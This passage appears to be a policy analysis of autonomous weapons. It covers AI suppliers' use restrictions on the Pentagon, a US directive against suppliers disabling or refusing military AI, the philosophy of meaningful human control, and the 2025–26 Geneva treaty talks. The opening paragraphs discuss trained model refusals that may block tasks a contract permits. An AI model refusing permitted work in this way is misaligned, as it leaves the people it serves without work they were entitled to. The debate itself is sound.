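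How much a supplier's condition interferes with command depends on when the commander learns of it. Planners know about a contract clause in advance and can choose another product for the tasks it rules out. Refusals trained into a model are harder to plan around, because the model may also refuse tasks the contract permits. A supplier that can change or switch off software during an operation could take away an option just when a commander needs it.

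NSPM-11 is aimed mainly at this last danger. It requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone who supports Anthropic's terms could accept much of this, since enemy hackers could also target a remote off switch. But the words "prevent use of" might cover a fixed refusal that the Pentagon knew about when it bought the model. Agencies must try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

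A supplier's terms give civilians fairly weak protection, because they stop the Pentagon from using that company's product in a fully autonomous weapon but not from building the weapon with another company's. The protection would be stronger if no rival could match the product, but that would also strengthen the objection that an unelected company was deciding what commanders could do. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. If this succeeds, a company that refuses will have less power to obstruct a commander or prevent a dangerous use.

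Anthropic's claim that Claude was not ready concerns reliability, which is a separate issue from the company's right to set terms. A developer may be better placed to judge reliability than a general or an undersecretary, and the Pentagon could use the developer's knowledge without giving it a veto. Before officials approve a weapon that contains a commercial model, they could require the developer to hand over its test results and a list of known failures, and to state in writing which uses it considers unsafe. Officials could still approve the weapon, but the developer's warning would be on file.

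## Proposals for international rules on human control

The Pentagon's directive and Anthropic's contract terms restrain only American forces. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate from the parties. The convention has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

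### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons for legality. In 2013 the British government said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this meant little unless the government explained what kind of control, and asked for meaningful human control over each attack. The group later argued that few people would accept a weapon that used force with no human control at all, and that it is hardly better if a person presses a button whenever a computer recommends it, with no idea what the weapon will hit.

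*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows they are morally responsible for it.

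Suppose a captain launches a loitering munition to stop an armoured column before it reaches a bridge. The munition will search 5 square kilometres for 20 minutes and dive at anything that looks like a tank. One way to check tracking is to ask whether the munition would act differently if a fact that matters to the captain changed.

| What changes | What the captain would want | What the munition does |
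|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a tractor | Hold fire | Holds fire, if its software can tell the difference |
| The tank leaves the marked area | Hold fire | Holds fire |
| The crew climbs out with hands raised | Hold fire | Attacks |
| The government agrees a ceasefire | Hold fire | Attacks, unless someone can still reach it |

The munition responds to the captain's reasons about place and usually about vehicle type, but not to a surrender or ceasefire. She can partly make up for this by launching only when neither is likely in the next 20 minutes. How well the munition meets the condition therefore depends on the mission as well as the software.

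The tracing condition is met if the captain has seen the test results, knows that the munition cannot recognise surrender and accepts responsibility for the attack. It is not met if a lieutenant launches the munition after a ten-minute lesson and the engineer who knew that it confused tractors with tanks never told the army. Both contributed to the attack, but neither understood enough to be responsible for it.

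Neither condition requires a person to approve each target, so a commander could meet both by setting limits in advance. An officer who approves a target in one minute from an outdated record may meet neither. But tracking and understanding are matters of degree, and the philosophers did not say how much of each is enough. A treaty would need limits that lawyers and officers could apply.

### The two-part approach

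Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The version described in Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross gave its reasons for a similar plan in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It "finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law of war, because the targets might be civilians, wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

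The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it may have become a civilian object again by the time a munition reaches it. That change is much less likely with a tank.

This restriction would matter in a war like Ukraine's, where both armies also move troops and supplies in civilian vans and pickups. A munition out of contact with its operator could not attack these vehicles on its own. The commander could still use a weapon whose operator selected the vehicle, but not if the enemy jammed the link before the operator selected it.

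A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war would mostly repeat existing law. A general ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new, and so would a rule that autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature. Much of the argument in Geneva is about whether to add such rules or only explain how existing ones apply.

### The experts' report of September 2026

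A group of government experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. They adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed practical limits in some detail. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

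The final report is more general. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. At that meeting, the ICRC said the report recalled general principles but did not turn them into the operational guidance that developers and users of the weapons need. Delegates' statements confirm some of what the experts kept and dropped, but leave it unclear whether several limits were kept.

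| Limit in the December 2025 draft | What it would stop or slow | What it would leave alone | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target, restricted to military objects | A search for civilian vans that troops sometimes use | A search for tanks or radars | Restriction to objects military by nature removed by July |
| Duration | A drone that waits beside a road for days | A 20-minute search | Unclear |
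| Area | Pursuit of a column beyond the marked square | Defence of a ship or base | Unclear |
| Number of attacks | A swarm that attacks until it has no munitions left | A single munition that destroys itself in its attack | Unclear |
| Human judgement and control | A launch whose legality nobody has assessed | Automatic missile defence that a captain has switched on | Kept, in different words |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | A drone that widens its own search | A change of route within the mission | Dropped |
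| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | A drone that lies dormant like a mine, with no timer | A munition out of contact that destroys itself on time | Unclear |

The draft gave no figures for these limits. A commander could choose an area of 500 square kilometres and a period of 24 hours if she could adequately anticipate and control the effects. Much like the Pentagon's directive, the draft would therefore require someone to set a limit but would not specify how tight it should be. A limit on the number of attacks would need the most care in missile defence, because a ship that may fire at only ten missiles could not fire at all of them if the enemy sent twelve.

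The deactivation clause in the Geneva draft was more flexible than the US Senate committee's text, which would require operators to be able to intervene. A timer could satisfy the clause, so a weapon such as the Harpy could comply without a radio link.

The wording on human control became weaker as the talks went on. The draft called for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which resembles the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive. In September the Italian delegate said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Alongside the experts' last session, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed an event whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

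Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. These cuts matter for the tracing condition because a captain cannot answer for a munition whose behaviour she cannot predict.

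In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

The experts agreed on a working definition after years of trying. Just before they adopted it, in den Bosch explained that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it "is capable of", not on what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. On this reading, a government could not avoid the rules by telling crews to leave an autonomous mode switched off.

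He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", much as the American directive explains its own version. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves. Like the directive, his explanation leaves open how long a scattered formation still counts as the group they identified.

### Positions and objections

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It said the weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, which would do little to restrain a government that wanted loose limits for itself.

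The United States praised the definition and the passages on human judgement. It asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, and for states to share information voluntarily about their own practice. On 3 September its delegate had said that the main remaining task was to state the law accurately. The United States did not reject a treaty outright in either statement, but news reports in November listed it among the opponents of binding rules.

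China said only that it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. A paper it submitted in 2022 described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover very few weapons, because any weapon with an off switch would be exempt.

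Ukraine's position is less clear. The news site LB.ua, in an article based mainly on The Guardian's reporting, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine would have much to lose from a rule requiring a radio link, because Russian jamming regularly cuts its drones off from their operators.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants the rules to cover a wide range of weapons. It called for prohibitions and for positive duties to keep meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Its *Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's statement that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. That statement remains in the final report.

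Türkiye gave the most detailed objections to a fixed standard. It told the experts that "control" should not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon should be allowed to protect itself and navigate within a mission a person has authorised. It also refused to read the report as requiring states to share source code. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked other states to recognise that countries face different threats.

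These objections are strong against any rule that requires a person to approve every shot, since approval can come too late to stop a fast missile. But the ICRC's proposal would allow automatic fire at missiles, and the December draft called only for control suited to the context. Neither would have forbidden most of the protective systems navies now use.

The ICRC's proposal would prohibit a border post from using a gun that fires automatically at people. A soldier would have to decide whether to fire, which might take ten seconds. A person running at 6 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time, so a guard who can see several hundred metres loses little by deciding for himself. The disadvantage is greater if many attackers come at once or the enemy cuts the guard's link to the gun.

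### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 parties to the convention, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

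The parties to the convention held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

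Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said participants had agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. AP reports that the agreed word was "elaborate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

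The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

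A mandate that leaves the legal form open can still lead to a treaty. In 2002 the same convention's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions without saying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But the new mandate lacks the word "negotiate", which the 2002 mandate included, and it gives opponents of a treaty another chance to block one in 2028. Its focus on applying existing law may also make it harder to add the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

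Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly or negotiate a separate treaty, and no single state could veto either effort. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also opposed moving them to another forum.

### Verification and reciprocity

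Singapore's warning raises an old problem in arms control. A government may hesitate to give up a weapon if it cannot check that its enemies have done the same. Past agreements have dealt with this in different ways.

| Agreement | Means of checking | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on poison gas, 1925 | No inspections, but many states reserved the right to reply in kind | European armies largely avoided gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s |
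| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Inspectors visited bases and counted missiles | The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | No inspections | No army appears to have used such lasers widely |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Members report on their stocks and their destruction | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but five European states left in 2025–26, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined |

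The mine treaty is probably the closest parallel to a treaty on autonomous weapons that the major powers do not join. It changed the behaviour of many armies, and for more than two decades its European members accepted a limit that Russia did not. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states withdrew from the treaty when they thought a Russian attack had become more likely and mines more useful.

Inspecting autonomous weapons would be much harder than counting missiles. Two drones that look identical may run different software, and an army could change the software the day after an inspection. States would also have to let foreigners examine code they regard as secret, and Türkiye has already refused to do so. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed could build some trust, but they would not reveal whether a government was lying.

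Investigators could check some limits after an attack. A downed drone may show how long its battery lasts, whether it has a self-destruct timer and what its computer can do. The experts' definition makes this evidence more useful, because it depends on a weapon's capability and not on the mode its crew used. But the wreck may not show whether a person chose the target in a particular strike, and the attacker would hold most of the records.

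An army's loss from keeping a limit that its opponents do not keep depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army launches 100 munitions and jamming cuts the links to 60 of them. If an operator must approve each attack, only the other 40 can strike, and with an 80% success rate they destroy 32 targets. If all 100 may attack without approval, with a 60% success rate, they destroy 60. If they may do so only in an area that contains 90% of the targets, they destroy 54. In this example, the army destroys 6 fewer targets under the area limit and 28 fewer under the approval rule.

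An army could therefore keep an area limit even if its enemy has none, especially since the limit also protects its own troops from mistakes. It would have a stronger case for refusing an approval rule unless the enemy accepts one too, or for seeking an exception when the enemy jams its communications. In a war with constant jamming, though, that exception would cover most attacks.

Some duties do not depend on what the enemy does. A soldier may not shoot a surrendering prisoner even if the other side has done so, and the same applies to a commander who launches a munition. For limits that go beyond these duties, states could copy the reservations to the Geneva Protocol and promise to comply only while their enemies do. Those reservations worked partly because a large gas attack is hard to hide. If nobody can prove whether a person or a machine chose a target, each side could claim that the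 other broke the promise first.
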